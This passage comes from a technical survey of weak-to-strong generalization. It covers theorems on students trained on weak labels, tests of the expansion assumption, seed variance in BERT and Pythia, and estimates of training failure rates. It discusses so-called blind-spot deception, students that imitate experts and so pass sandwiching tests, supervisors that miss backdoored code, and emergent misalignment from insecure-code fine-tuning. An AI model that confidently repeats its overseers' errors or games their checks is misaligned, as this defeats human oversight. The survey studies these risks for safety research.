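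These results show that a student needs a good representation, but they don't test the theorem's explanation. Training only a final layer is a convex problem, so a bad starting point can't trap the student in a poor local minimum. The early students more likely failed because their representations didn't yet contain the concept. This fits the study's finding that a linear classifier's accuracy on the representation (R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness) predicted the student's performance better than the pretraining loss did. Pretraining isn't necessary in every setting, since the random feature students had none.

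*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) models the correct reward as a sum over several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in the input space. It assumes that pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a small subspace without identifying the direction itself. In the paper's simulation, the input has 1,024 dimensions and the subspace has 128. The supervisor is a small network that has learned one of the tasks almost perfectly.

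The student generates its own inputs, nearly all of them inside the subspace for the supervisor's task. The supervisor scores them, and the student trains on a nonlinear transformation of the scores. The number of steps the student needs to find that task's direction grows with the 3/2 power of the subspace's dimension and hardly depends on the dimension of the full input. The student also keeps the directions it had already learned for other tasks, provided these tasks have many more neurons than the supervisor's task or count for much less in the reward.

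However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will outperform its supervisor on the supervisor's own task, because the accuracy it guarantees for the learned direction is limited by the supervisor's error. The student surpasses its supervisor by retaining abilities that the supervisor lacks. The theory therefore explains how a student can learn from a weak model without losing those abilities, but it doesn't establish whether the student corrects the weak model's mistakes.

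For comparison, Awano and Suzuki trained the same kind of student on correct labels with random inputs. Its neurons for the second task drifted from their own direction toward the first task's. With weak labels, the second task's neurons stayed in place, and neurons for the first task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction if they started sufficiently aligned with it and met a condition on the signs of their coefficients. The two procedures used different inputs and transformed the labels differently, so the weak labels alone don't account for the difference. Awano and Suzuki's proof covers only the first layer of the network and curves that are symmetric around zero, and all their experiments used synthetic data.

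### Which changes break which mechanism

The changes a developer is likely to make affect each mechanism differently. In the table, "wrong preference" means the student's bias favors something other than the correct function.

| Mechanism | More weak labels | Longer training | Larger student | Wrong preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Already unlimited | Student becomes a copy | No harm | Gain shrinks or disappears |
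| Ridge penalty | No harm if λ stays fixed | No effect, since the solution is exact | Gain may disappear if weights outnumber labels | Error can rise |
| Exact fit with small weights | Helps, but imitation expected eventually | No harm | Helps if the correct direction keeps its share of variance | Student guesses or imitates |
| Start near the answer | Same as longer training | Student drifts back toward the supervisor in simulations | Not analyzed | Student fails to learn |
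| Known subspace | Not analyzed past the stopping point | Not analyzed past the stopping point | Not analyzed | No guarantee |

A ridge penalty keeps its effect as labels are added only because λ sets its weight relative to the average error per label. If the penalty's weight is fixed relative to the total error instead, its effect shrinks with more labels. A penalty equivalent to λ = 0.25 with 1,000 labels is equivalent to λ = 0.0025 with 100,000, and the student in the first row of the ridge example then has an error of 0.249, almost the same as its supervisor's. The effect of the Bayesian learner's fixed preference for the truth shrank in the same way.

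Too many labels can harm a student trained without a penalty or an early stop, just as too much training can. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression trained to convergence, with the same features for student and supervisor. The student outperforms the supervisor only with an intermediate number of labels, since too few provide little signal and too many pass on the supervisor's noise. When the student gets extra random features, the amount of supervisor error it filters out depends on whichever is scarcer, labels or features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyzes convolutional networks and finds that with abundant labels the gain appears early in training. In its experiments, accuracy later often fell to the supervisor's level or below. With fewer labels, early stopping wasn't strictly necessary.

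Student size has a different effect here than in the misfit and expansion theorems, where adding functions to the student's class can only weaken the guarantee. A very wide random feature student can represent all of its supervisor's errors, but it learns them late, so it still outperforms the supervisor if training stops in time.

Regularization, early stopping and pretraining can all fail if the student's inductive biases favor the supervisor's errors, because all three rely on the correct function being easier for the student to learn than those errors. That is plausible when the errors follow intricate patterns, but less so when they follow a simple rule, like the mislabeling of long examples that Burns and colleagues' students picked up quickly. In the early-stopping example, if the student learns the correct pattern at a rate of 0.01 and the errors at a rate of 1, its error stays above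 the supervisor's 0.10 throughout training, so no stopping time makes it better than the supervisor.

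## Can a favorable bias be confirmed without correct labels?

The theorems and mechanisms so far all depend on facts about the student or its data, and a developer would want to check those facts before relying on them. The developer has little need for this check on a task with correct labels, since they can measure the student's errors directly. The check would be most valuable, but also hardest to do, on tasks for which nobody has correct labels.

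### Estimating expansion from a sample

The most detailed attempt to test such an assumption concerns expansion, the requirement that correctly labeled examples have enough mislabeled neighbors. Lang and colleagues start from the functions that the student could learn. Each function defines a set U, made up of the correctly labeled examples on which it is both right and robust. For every U above a minimum size, they compare two shares:

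ratio = (share of mislabeled examples with a neighbor in U) / (share of correctly labeled examples in U)

The expansion constant c is the smallest of these ratios.

Counting examples gives the denominator, but the numerator is harder to estimate because two reviews in a sample are almost never paraphrases of each other. The sample may contain no neighbors, even if every review has many in the full population. Lang and colleagues therefore use a neighbor oracle, which produces a correctly labeled neighbor for a given mislabeled example. If the new example falls in U, the original has a neighbor in U. Suppose this happens for 76 of 100 mislabeled reviews, and U contains 90% of the correctly labeled ones. The ratio is then 0.76/0.90 ≈ 0.84. Because the oracle produces only one neighbor per example, it can miss neighbors in U, but any it finds there are real. Apart from sampling error, the estimate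 for a given set is therefore never too high.

A theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, sampling error makes no set's estimated ratio exceed its true ratio by more than an amount roughly proportional to √(V/n). Here n is the number of mislabeled examples in the sample, and V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how many different sets the student's functions can pick out. Suppose each set must contain at least half of the correctly labeled examples, δ is 0.05, and the sample has twice as many correctly labeled examples as mislabeled ones. Because the bound's constants are large, even with V = 1 it takes about 3.7 million mislabeled examples to guarantee an overestimate of at most 0.1, while Lang and colleagues' own test had a few hundred.

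Finding the smallest ratio is a separate problem. A sample of 1,000 correctly labeled examples has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Checking the expansion of all subsets exactly is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large dataset. The theorem requires expansion only for the sets that the student's functions define, but it is unknown whether a fast algorithm exists for this narrower check.

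Lang and colleagues instead estimate c by training the student five times on different random subsets of the data, calculating the ratio for the set that each trained student defines, and keeping the smallest ratio. The minimum over these five sets can't be lower than the minimum over all the sets, so the estimate can be too high, whereas using the oracle can make it too low.

### The film-review test

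They applied the procedure to IMDb, a collection of 50,000 film reviews split evenly between training and testing. The supervisor was the word rule based on "incredible" and "horrible", which labels only 6% of the reviews. The student was a linear probe on SentenceBERT's representation.

The neighbors were paraphrases. For a mislabeled review, a paraphrase model first wrote a version with neither word, and GPT-4 then rewrote one sentence to include the word that leads to the correct label. For example, a complaint that watching the film was "an incredible burden" became one about "a horrible burden".

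| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Word rule's error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with the rule (worst of five runs) | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error (worst of five runs) | 0.04 | 0.35 |

On negative reviews, the bound was below the rule's error, and the student improved on the rule. On positive reviews, expansion was lower and the bound was above the rule's error, so the theorem did not guarantee improvement. The worst run was slightly less accurate than the rule.

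The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because an upper bound of 0.37 on the student's error doesn't mean the student will fail. The error could be anywhere below that. Over all five runs, the student averaged 69.1% accuracy on positive reviews (standard deviation 4.6 points), slightly better than the rule's 67.1%.

The figures for negative reviews are also inconsistent. Lang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95.5% over five runs, which is an error of 4.5%, and the worst run's error can't be lower than the average. If the reported standard deviation of 1.4 points describes the same runs, the worst error must have been above 5%, about level with the bound.

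The bounds in the table also leave out the term for examples on which the student isn't robust. In the version of the theorem given earlier, if the student weren't robust on 5% of examples, this term would add only 0.014 to the bound for negative reviews but about 0.10 to the bound for positive ones.

On reviews that the rule doesn't label, the student's worst error was 0.16 for negative reviews and 0.29 for positive ones, within the bounds of 0.37 and 0.33. As the theory suggests, a bag-of-words student trained on the same labels matched the rule's accuracy exactly on the labeled reviews of each class and called every unlabeled review negative. Its accuracy on the whole test set was 50.1%, compared with 81.8% for the SentenceBERT probe and 89.4% for the same kind of probe trained on correct labels.

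### The labels that the check needs

The procedure uses correct labels to separate mislabeled reviews from correctly labeled ones, to identify where the student is right (which determines the members of U), and to train a classifier that discards paraphrases whose sentiment has changed. This classifier is wrong on about 11% of test reviews.

A developer who has correct labels can compare the student's answers with them. The expansion estimate then helps explain an improvement the developer can already see. Lang and colleagues intend the estimate as evidence that their assumptions hold on real data.

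A developer could check robustness with fewer labels by comparing the student's answers to a text with its answers to paraphrases of that text. But a student can be robust and still wrong. For example, a student that classifies cows and camels by background can give the same wrong answer for neighboring photographs that share a background.

### Misfit as a predictor of gain

Misfit needs no correct labels, and under the assumptions of the misfit inequality it is a lower limit on the student's gain. Realizability is one of those assumptions, and whether the student can represent the correct function is hard to know without correct labels. Li and Cai derive an exact formula that shows how much depends on it. As before, f is the correct function, g the supervisor's and s the student's. If the student learns the closest function to g in a linear set (one that contains every weighted sum of its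 members), then

gain = misfit − 2 · E[f · (g − s)]

The difference g − s is the part of the supervisor's output that the student could not fit. If the student can represent f, this part is uncorrelated with f, so the last term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. Otherwise, the last term can have either sign.

Take the review and its paraphrase again, with a student that has to give both the same score. The supervisor scores them 0.9 and 0.5, and the student learns 0.7 for both. The misfit is 0.04, whatever the correct scores are:

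| Correct scores | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

The developer sees the same texts, labels and student in every row. Only the first row satisfies realizability. In the last row, the supervisor correctly identified a difference between the texts, and the misfit measures what the student lost by missing it.

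Low misfit is also ambiguous. A student with no misfit is exactly as accurate as its supervisor, so whether low misfit is desirable depends on whether the supervisor is right.

Even with realizability, misfit doesn't show which of several students is best. In the earlier example with two supervisors, one student learned 0.6 for both texts and the other learned 0.8, with gains of 0.09 and 0.01. The first student is better if both correct scores are 0.5, but the second is perfect if both are 0.8, and the gains are the same in either case.

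Li and Cai prove that more unlabeled data can't resolve such cases. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, supervisors and students but different correct functions. Training on the first supervisor raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. The best ratio of the first supervisor to the second also changes, from 5:3 to 3:5. Any method that uses no correct labels, even one that trains unlimited numbers of students, will in one of the two worlds have at least a 50% chance of being wrong about whether training raises or lowers the error.

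Predictions based on the models' representations need another source for the information that correct labels would supply. Li and Cai credit Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) with measures that need no labels and predict weak-to-strong trends under particular models of the representations. Such a prediction is only as reliable as the assumption that one of those models describes the task. The similarity score of Goel and colleagues does require labels, because its correction for chance uses both models' accuracies.

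### Filling the gap with a few correct labels

The only unknown in the formula for the gain is the average of f · (g − s), which a developer can estimate from a modest sample of correct labels. If the correct scores lie between 0 and 1 and the student's scores never differ from the supervisor's by more than 0.2, then by Li and Cai's general bound, about 740 correct labels are enough to estimate the gain to within 0.04 with 95% confidence.

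Comparing m supervisors requires at most m − 1 such averages, however many features the student has. The number of labels needed to get the direction of every gain right depends on how closely related the unknown averages are. In simulations with identical averages, about 100 to 110 labels gave a 90% chance of getting every direction right, whether there were 2 averages or 256. With independent averages, the same chance required 175 labels for 2 averages and 749 for 256.

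Correct labels are useful for more than confirming a supervisor's accuracy, which doesn't by itself determine the student's error. Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error depends on whether the supervisors' largest errors lie in a direction that the student can represent. In a larger constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when the errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. All these experiments used synthetic data, so they don't show how often the most accurate supervisor would be the wrong choice in practice.

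The theory covers squared error and students whose output is a linear function of their labels, such as a final layer trained on a fixed representation. It doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole network, except where a linear approximation holds. The correct labels also have to come from the task itself, and a random sample can miss the inputs that matter most. If 2% of programs contain a backdoor, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them. If 0.1% do, even a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none.

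### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

A student's confidence might also be a warning sign if the student is sure of its answers on inputs where its supervisor is undecided. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* with two Llama language models, a 3-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student. They took 15,000 pairs of chat responses from each of two datasets in which people had chosen the less harmful response in each pair, and split each sample into three equal parts. The supervisor trained on people's choices in the first part, then labeled the second part to train the student. The third part, labeled with people's choices, was the test set.

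Each model was trained either by fine-tuning on the preferred responses or by reinforcement learning, which gives four combinations per dataset and eight settings in total. A model's confidence in a response is a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to the two responses. A confidence of 0.5 means no preference.

Osooli and colleagues count a student's error as a blind-spot error if the student's confidence in the response that people preferred is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. They call the share of the student's errors that are blind-spot errors "blind-spot deception", although it doesn't measure intent. This share was 45.7% in one setting and between 0.2% and 16.2% in the other seven.

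The proposed warning sign is the variance of the student's confidence when the supervisor labels the same data three times. Across the eight settings, its rank correlation with the share of blind-spot errors was 0.929, or 0.893 without the most extreme setting. But on one dataset, the setting with the highest variance had a blind-spot share of 7.3%, while another with lower variance had 16.2%. Osooli and colleagues call the correlations exploratory because there are so few settings.

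The correlation may also be partly due to how the variance was calculated. It is the variance of the student's confidence in whichever response the supervisor prefers, so if the supervisor's preference flips, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.1. Confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.142, while 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.009. The variance is therefore highest where the student is confident and the supervisor is uncertain. A blind-spot error meets both of these conditions and also requires the student to be wrong. These students were wrong on 47% to 56% of the test pairs, about as often as if they had guessed. With such students, almost any measure of confidence in the supervisor's uncertain region would correlate with confident errors there.

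The published figures for the most extreme setting also conflict. The stated standard deviation of the student's confidence on the 5,000 test pairs is 0.117, but the counts of confident errors imply that it is at least 0.167.

Calculating the variance requires no correct labels, but testing whether it predicts errors required 5,000 human-labeled pairs from each dataset. The variance also can't be used to detect a student that confidently imitates its supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor labels the backdoored programs "secure" every time and the student confidently agrees, the variance is zero even though both are wrong. Osooli and colleagues haven't yet tested whether using the variance to choose or train students reduces the students' errors.

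### From model supervisors to people

The supervisors in these tests were small models, word rules and simulated functions, whereas people would provide the labels for a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues describe two differences that could make weak-to-strong generalization work better in their experiments than it would with human supervisors.

They call the first one imitation saliency. A superhuman model will probably represent human behavior clearly, including human mistakes, whereas the strong models in the experiments may have no features that help predict a small model's mistakes. Imitation may therefore be easier to avoid in the experiments than with superhuman models. Their own test supports this, since students lost nearly all of their gain once the prompt contained the supervisor's label.

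The second difference is pretraining leakage. The strong models learned from human-written text, much of which shows people doing the test tasks well, so weak labels may only need to bring out abilities that the text already demonstrates. Nobody has written text that demonstrates superhuman performance, so a model's superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out.

Some human errors could also be easier to correct. If many people label the data and make independent mistakes, the errors resemble random label flips, which students tend to filter out. Misconceptions that most people share would behave more like a small model's predictable errors. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children label data, which would let researchers measure at least some human errors instead of guessing at them.

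One possible reply to both concerns is that developers can test a student on easier tasks with known answers. Non-experts would supply the weak labels and experts the correct ones. Burns and colleagues note that their setup resembles an existing proposal of this kind, called "sandwiching", which uses weak and strong human evaluators. Suppose junior programmers label programs as secure or insecure, and security experts know the right answers. The test can tell some students apart but not others:

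| What the student has learned to answer | Programs that experts can judge | Programs that experts can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| What a junior programmer would say | Fails the test | Repeats junior programmers' mistakes |
| What an expert would say | Passes the test | Repeats experts' mistakes |
| Whether the program is secure | Passes the test | Answers correctly |

The second and third students give the same answers on every program in the test. The second is a version of the human simulator, with the expert as the person being simulated, and the third is a version of the direct translator. Pretraining leakage makes the second student more plausible, because the pretraining text contains many expert judgments about code.

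The reply therefore works only if a student biased toward the truth on tasks people can check has the same bias on tasks they can't. Passing more tests doesn't establish this. If a student passes 100 tests chosen at random from some population of tasks, its failure rate on that population is below 3% with 95% confidence. But the tasks without known answers aren't a random sample from that population, because they are the ones people can't judge.

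Results don't always carry over even between tasks with known answers. Plain fine-tuning did much worse in reward modeling than on language tasks, and the best method found by Wen and colleagues' agents did much worse on code than on mathematics. Burns and colleagues checked their students' answers against the correct ones many times while developing their methods. To guard against tuning the methods to particular tests, they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks. This shows whether a method works on new tasks of the same kind, but people already knew the answers to those tasks too.

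The tests would be harder to pass by imitating experts if they used questions whose correct answers were discovered only after experts had answered them wrongly. For example, researchers sometimes find a security hole in a program years after experts approved it, and a student that copies expert opinion from before the discovery would call the program secure. This method works only if the student's pretraining data end before the discovery, and it covers only flaws that people eventually found.

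## What does a high-probability claim over training randomness cover?

A developer who can't confirm that a student's bias is favorable might settle for a claim about frequency, namely that the training recipe rarely produces a bad student. For a fixed architecture, pretrained model and training procedure, the claim is

P[err(s) > ε] ≤ δ

A high-probability claim has the form P(err(s) > ε) ≤ δ, where s is the student that a single run produces, err(s) is the share of inputs from a given distribution on which s is wrong, and P is the probability over training randomness. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a run has at most a 1% chance of producing a student that is wrong on more than 5% of inputs.

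| Varies from run to run | Stays the same in every run |
|---|---|
| Initial values of new parameters, such as a final layer | Architecture |
| Order of the training examples | Pretrained weights |
| Sample of inputs that the supervisor labels | Loss, learning rate and stopping time |
| | Supervisor, including any rule its errors follow |
| | Distribution of inputs |

The failure probability δ covers only the left column, but most of a student's inductive bias comes from the right column, which includes architecture and pretraining. If these make the supervisor's function the easiest one to learn, the student will copy it in nearly every run, and the claim will be false for any small δ.

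Pretrained weights are in the right column because developers usually start from one finished model. If a developer pretrains a new model for each student, the pretraining seed also varies, and δ can be very different.

### What is random in the theorems

The theorems about weak-to-strong generalization differ in what they treat as random, and some involve no training randomness at all.

| Result | What the probability or average is over | Amount of data |
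|---|---|---|
| Misfit inequality, basic version | Inputs only | Unlimited |
| Misfit inequality with error terms | Draw of the training examples | Finite |
| Expansion theorem | Inputs only | Not specified |
| Early stopping in random feature networks | Random first-layer weights | Unlimited |
| Exact fit with small weights | Draw of the training examples | Limit as n grows |
| Start near the answer | Examples seen during training (average only) | Long training |

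In the expansion theorem, Lang and colleagues define every error rate as a probability over inputs. Their bound applies to any student that is robust enough and fits the weak labels well enough, however it was trained. Training randomness matters only because some runs may produce a student that doesn't meet these conditions. The theorem doesn't limit how often that happens, so it doesn't give a failure probability δ for training.

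In the random feature networks, the only randomness is in the draw of the fixed first-layer weights. A fine-tuned language model has no layer of fixed random weights, so a probability over random features can't be read as a probability over fine-tuning seeds.

Wu and Sahai's student also has no random starting point, so two runs on the same data produce the same student. Their result is asymptotic too, so it describes the limit as n grows and doesn't give an error or a δ for any particular n. For instance, an error of n^(−0.1) tends to zero, but it is 0.50 at n = 1,000 and still 0.10 at n = 10 billion.

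A bound on the average over runs implies only a weak claim about individual runs. If the average error rate is at most 0.01, then at most 10% of runs can have an error rate of 0.1 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 0.01. For a claim that covers all but a fraction δ = 0.001 of runs, the same reasoning only limits the error rate to 10, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 1.

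None of the results in the table covers the case a developer is most likely to face, which is fine-tuning a whole pretrained network with a randomly initialized final layer and a random data order. The available evidence for that case comes from repeating the training and comparing the outcomes.

### A hundred runs of BERT

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence implies another. They varied only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples.

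All 100 models did about equally well on new examples of the same kind. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that uses the shortcut answers that it does. The three bottom rows show accuracy on sentence types where the shortcut gives the wrong answer and guessing would score 50%.

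| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66.2% |
| Sentences with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Whether a high-probability claim holds for this recipe depends on the inputs. On ordinary examples, all 100 runs satisfy the claim with ε = 0.20. On swapped sentences, the outcome depends heavily on the seed, and ordinary test accuracy barely distinguishes a good run from a bad one. On passive sentences, every run fails, so the failure must come from something the runs share, such as the training data or BERT's pretrained weights.

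All 100 models were also wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary examples, about a third of the errors in a typical run. McCoy and colleagues note that some of these examples are arguably mislabeled, while others require counting or knowledge of the world.

They attribute the differences between runs to the many solutions that fit the training data about equally well, and suggest that models with stronger inductive biases would vary less. Later work supports the idea that these solutions are distinct. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that the runs that used sentence structure and the runs that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training loss in the space of possible weights.

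Some of the variation between training runs reflects only the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation between runs of 0.80 percentage points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 points over the whole distribution of inputs, so most of the difference between its runs would disappear on a large enough test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of the difference would remain.

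### Seeds in newer language models

BERT's pretrained weights were the same in all 100 runs, and McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining might produce even more variation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this with 278 small language models that differed only in their pretraining seed. The models learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never saw the cities' coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each connecting a pair of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed cities from the two groups.

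The final pretraining losses of the 278 models were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 models reached 0.30. Pretraining loss and accuracy on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning were both poor predictors of which models would reach it. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss were among the 15.

Seven of the models were each fine-tuned 14 times with different data orders. Good and bad models stayed that way, and the fine-tuning seed made a large difference only for models near the boundary. If failure means an accuracy below 0.30, the failure probability δ is about 0.95 when a new model is pretrained each time. When the pretrained model is fixed and only the fine-tuning seed varies, δ is much smaller for a good model and close to 1 for a bad one.

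Yang and Park also pretrained models on data in which no statement connected a city in the Americas with one elsewhere. All 30 fine-tuning runs from these models scored 0.20 or less. Fine-tuning them on statements that did connect the two groups didn't help in any of 25 runs. The pretraining data caused a failure that no seed avoided. But the models were tiny and the task artificial, so the size of these effects may not carry over to large language models.

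Pretraining looks more stable in studies that measure average behavior on ordinary text. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 new pretraining runs of the Pythia language models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outliers. At the largest size, training loss spiked in two of the nine runs, and *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) finds that the final predictions of these two runs differed much more from those of the other seeds. With two outliers in nine runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true outlier rate is about 3% to 60%.

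Larger models may vary less across seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions first converged and then diverged. They later converged again in larger models, but not in smaller ones. Agreement was less reliable on rare words than on common ones, so high average agreement can hide disagreement on unusual inputs.

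For large models, the evidence usually rests on very few runs. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment. This happens when training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each and compared them with versions trained on secure code. The effect was statistically significant with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three others. That doesn't prove that the seed mattered in those three, because two similar results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

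Their results on early stopping are more directly relevant to weak-to-strong training. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint before significant misalignment was at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who used the first run to decide to stop at step 24 would have trained the second for twice as long as was safe.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) tried to reach better-aligned solutions by changing the learning schedule, but found no strong examples at a similar or lower training loss. They could also predict a model's alignment scores after fine-tuning from its internal activations beforehand. Like the city experiment, this suggests that much of the outcome is settled before fine-tuning begins.

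These studies show that runs can differ widely in how they generalize. But they didn't train students on a weak supervisor's labels, so they don't show how often the seed determines whether a student copies its supervisor.

### Training as random sampling

If the probability of reaching each function were known, δ would be the total probability of all the functions with an error above ε. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tried to measure such probabilities for small networks trained from scratch. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the version of gradient descent that uses a small random batch of examples at each step. They compared two quantities for each function f and training set S:

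- P_SGD(f | S) is the share of training runs that end at f.
- P_B(f | S) is a Bayesian posterior. Imagine drawing a network's parameters at random, over and over, and discarding every network that gets any training label wrong. P_B is the share of the remaining networks that compute f.

The second quantity expresses an architecture's inductive bias as a probability and involves no training. Suppose only the animal and background functions fit a set of cow and camel photographs. If one in 10¹⁰ random draws of the parameters gives the animal function and one in 10¹² gives the background function, the animal function has a posterior probability of about 99%.

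In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 images. They defined a function by its answers on 100 test images, so 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions fit the training set. They estimated P_B with a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of very wide random networks, because random draws would almost never fit 10,000 labels.

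The two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, and in both cases a few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the total probability. The average test error was 1.88% for trained networks and 1.61% for the Bayesian estimate. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias toward functions that generalize well comes mainly from the architecture, not from a special property of gradient descent.

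Agreement to within a factor of ten is impressive on a scale of 10³⁰ but too coarse for setting δ, because a predicted failure rate of 0.1% could be 1% in practice. The match was also weaker for rare functions. About 2.3% of training runs ended at functions that never appeared in the Bayesian sample, and a δ of 0.1% concerns even rarer events.

P_B counts only networks that fit every training label, so the correct function has a probability of zero if any weak label is wrong. The digit experiment used correct labels, so it doesn't show how likely it is that a network fitting all the weak labels will be right on other inputs.

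In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) extend the idea to a language model. They measure how far the trained weights can move in random directions before the model's predictions change noticeably. They use these distances to estimate the volume of the region in which the model behaves almost identically, and from that volume, the probability that random initial weights would fall inside the region. For a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

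A larger region means that the architecture favors that behavior more strongly. Scherlis and Belrose tested this by training an image classifier to fit its training data but do badly on held-out images. As they had predicted, its region was smaller than a normally trained classifier's.

These volumes can't yet be used to calculate δ. Telling a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 10% requires knowing the ratio between the volumes of good and bad solutions to within a factor of 100. The simplest estimate of a region's volume is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude, because most of the volume comes from a few directions in which the region extends very far. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling those directions more often, but they don't know how close it is to the true volume. The probability of drawing a network at random also differs from the probability that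 training reaches it. To estimate the second probability, they propose measuring the set of starting points from which training leads to a given behavior, but they leave this to future work.

### What 300 clean runs would show

Without a way to calculate δ, a developer can estimate it by repeating the training and counting failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 0.01, this is 4.9%. So 300 runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs:

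| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three seeds is a realistic number for a large model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, uses three and notes that comparisons across many seeds are rare because fine-tuning is expensive.

The calculation also requires the developer to notice every failure. If a test catches only half of the failing students, 300 clean results put the failure rate below 2% instead of 1%. Clean results give no upper bound on the rate of failures that occur only on tasks nobody can check.

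Finally, the limit applies only to what varied between the runs. If all 300 students came from one pretrained model and one set of weak labels, the result describes other students fine-tuned from that model on those labels. It is little evidence about the next pretrained model, because the developer has tested only one, and one success only puts the failure rate across pretrained models below 95%.

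### When every run shares the bias

Suppose a developer is 90% confident that the student's bias is favorable. If it is, each run fails with probability 0.001, and if it isn't, each run fails with probability 0.99. The overall probability that a run fails is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.0999

or about 10%. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that the bias is unfavorable. Reducing the 0.001 to zero would lower the total only from 9.99% to 9.9%.

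The 90% is a degree of belief about a fixed fact, not a frequency. Every training run has the same inductive bias, so the runs tend to succeed or fail together. If one run fails, the next fails with 98% probability, compared with 10% if the runs were independent.

The developer can train several students and either take a majority vote, which fails if most of them fail, or keep the best one, which works if at least one succeeds.

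| Method | Failure if the bias is favorable | Failure if it is unfavorable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.1% | 99% | 9.99% |
| Majority vote of 3 | 0.0003% | 99.97% | 9.997% |
| Majority vote of 101 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| Best of 10 | Almost 0 | 90.4% | 9.04% |
| Best of 300 | Almost 0 | 4.9% | 0.49% |

Majority voting makes the total slightly worse. It removes the rare successes under an unfavorable bias as well as the rare failures under a favorable one. For example, a vote among all 100 BERT models would have been right on at most about 3% of the passive sentences. Voting helps on inputs that most runs get right. If each of 101 independent students has a 30% chance of misclassifying an image, the majority is almost always right, but if that chance is 70%, the majority is almost always wrong.

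Choosing the best of 300 students reduces the risk a great deal, but the developer needs correct labels or some other reliable test to recognize the few good students among many bad ones. With such a test, even a single run would be very informative. Success has a probability of 0.999 under the favorable bias and 0.01 under the unfavorable one, so one confirmed success would reduce the developer's credence in the unfavorable bias from 10% to about 0.1%.

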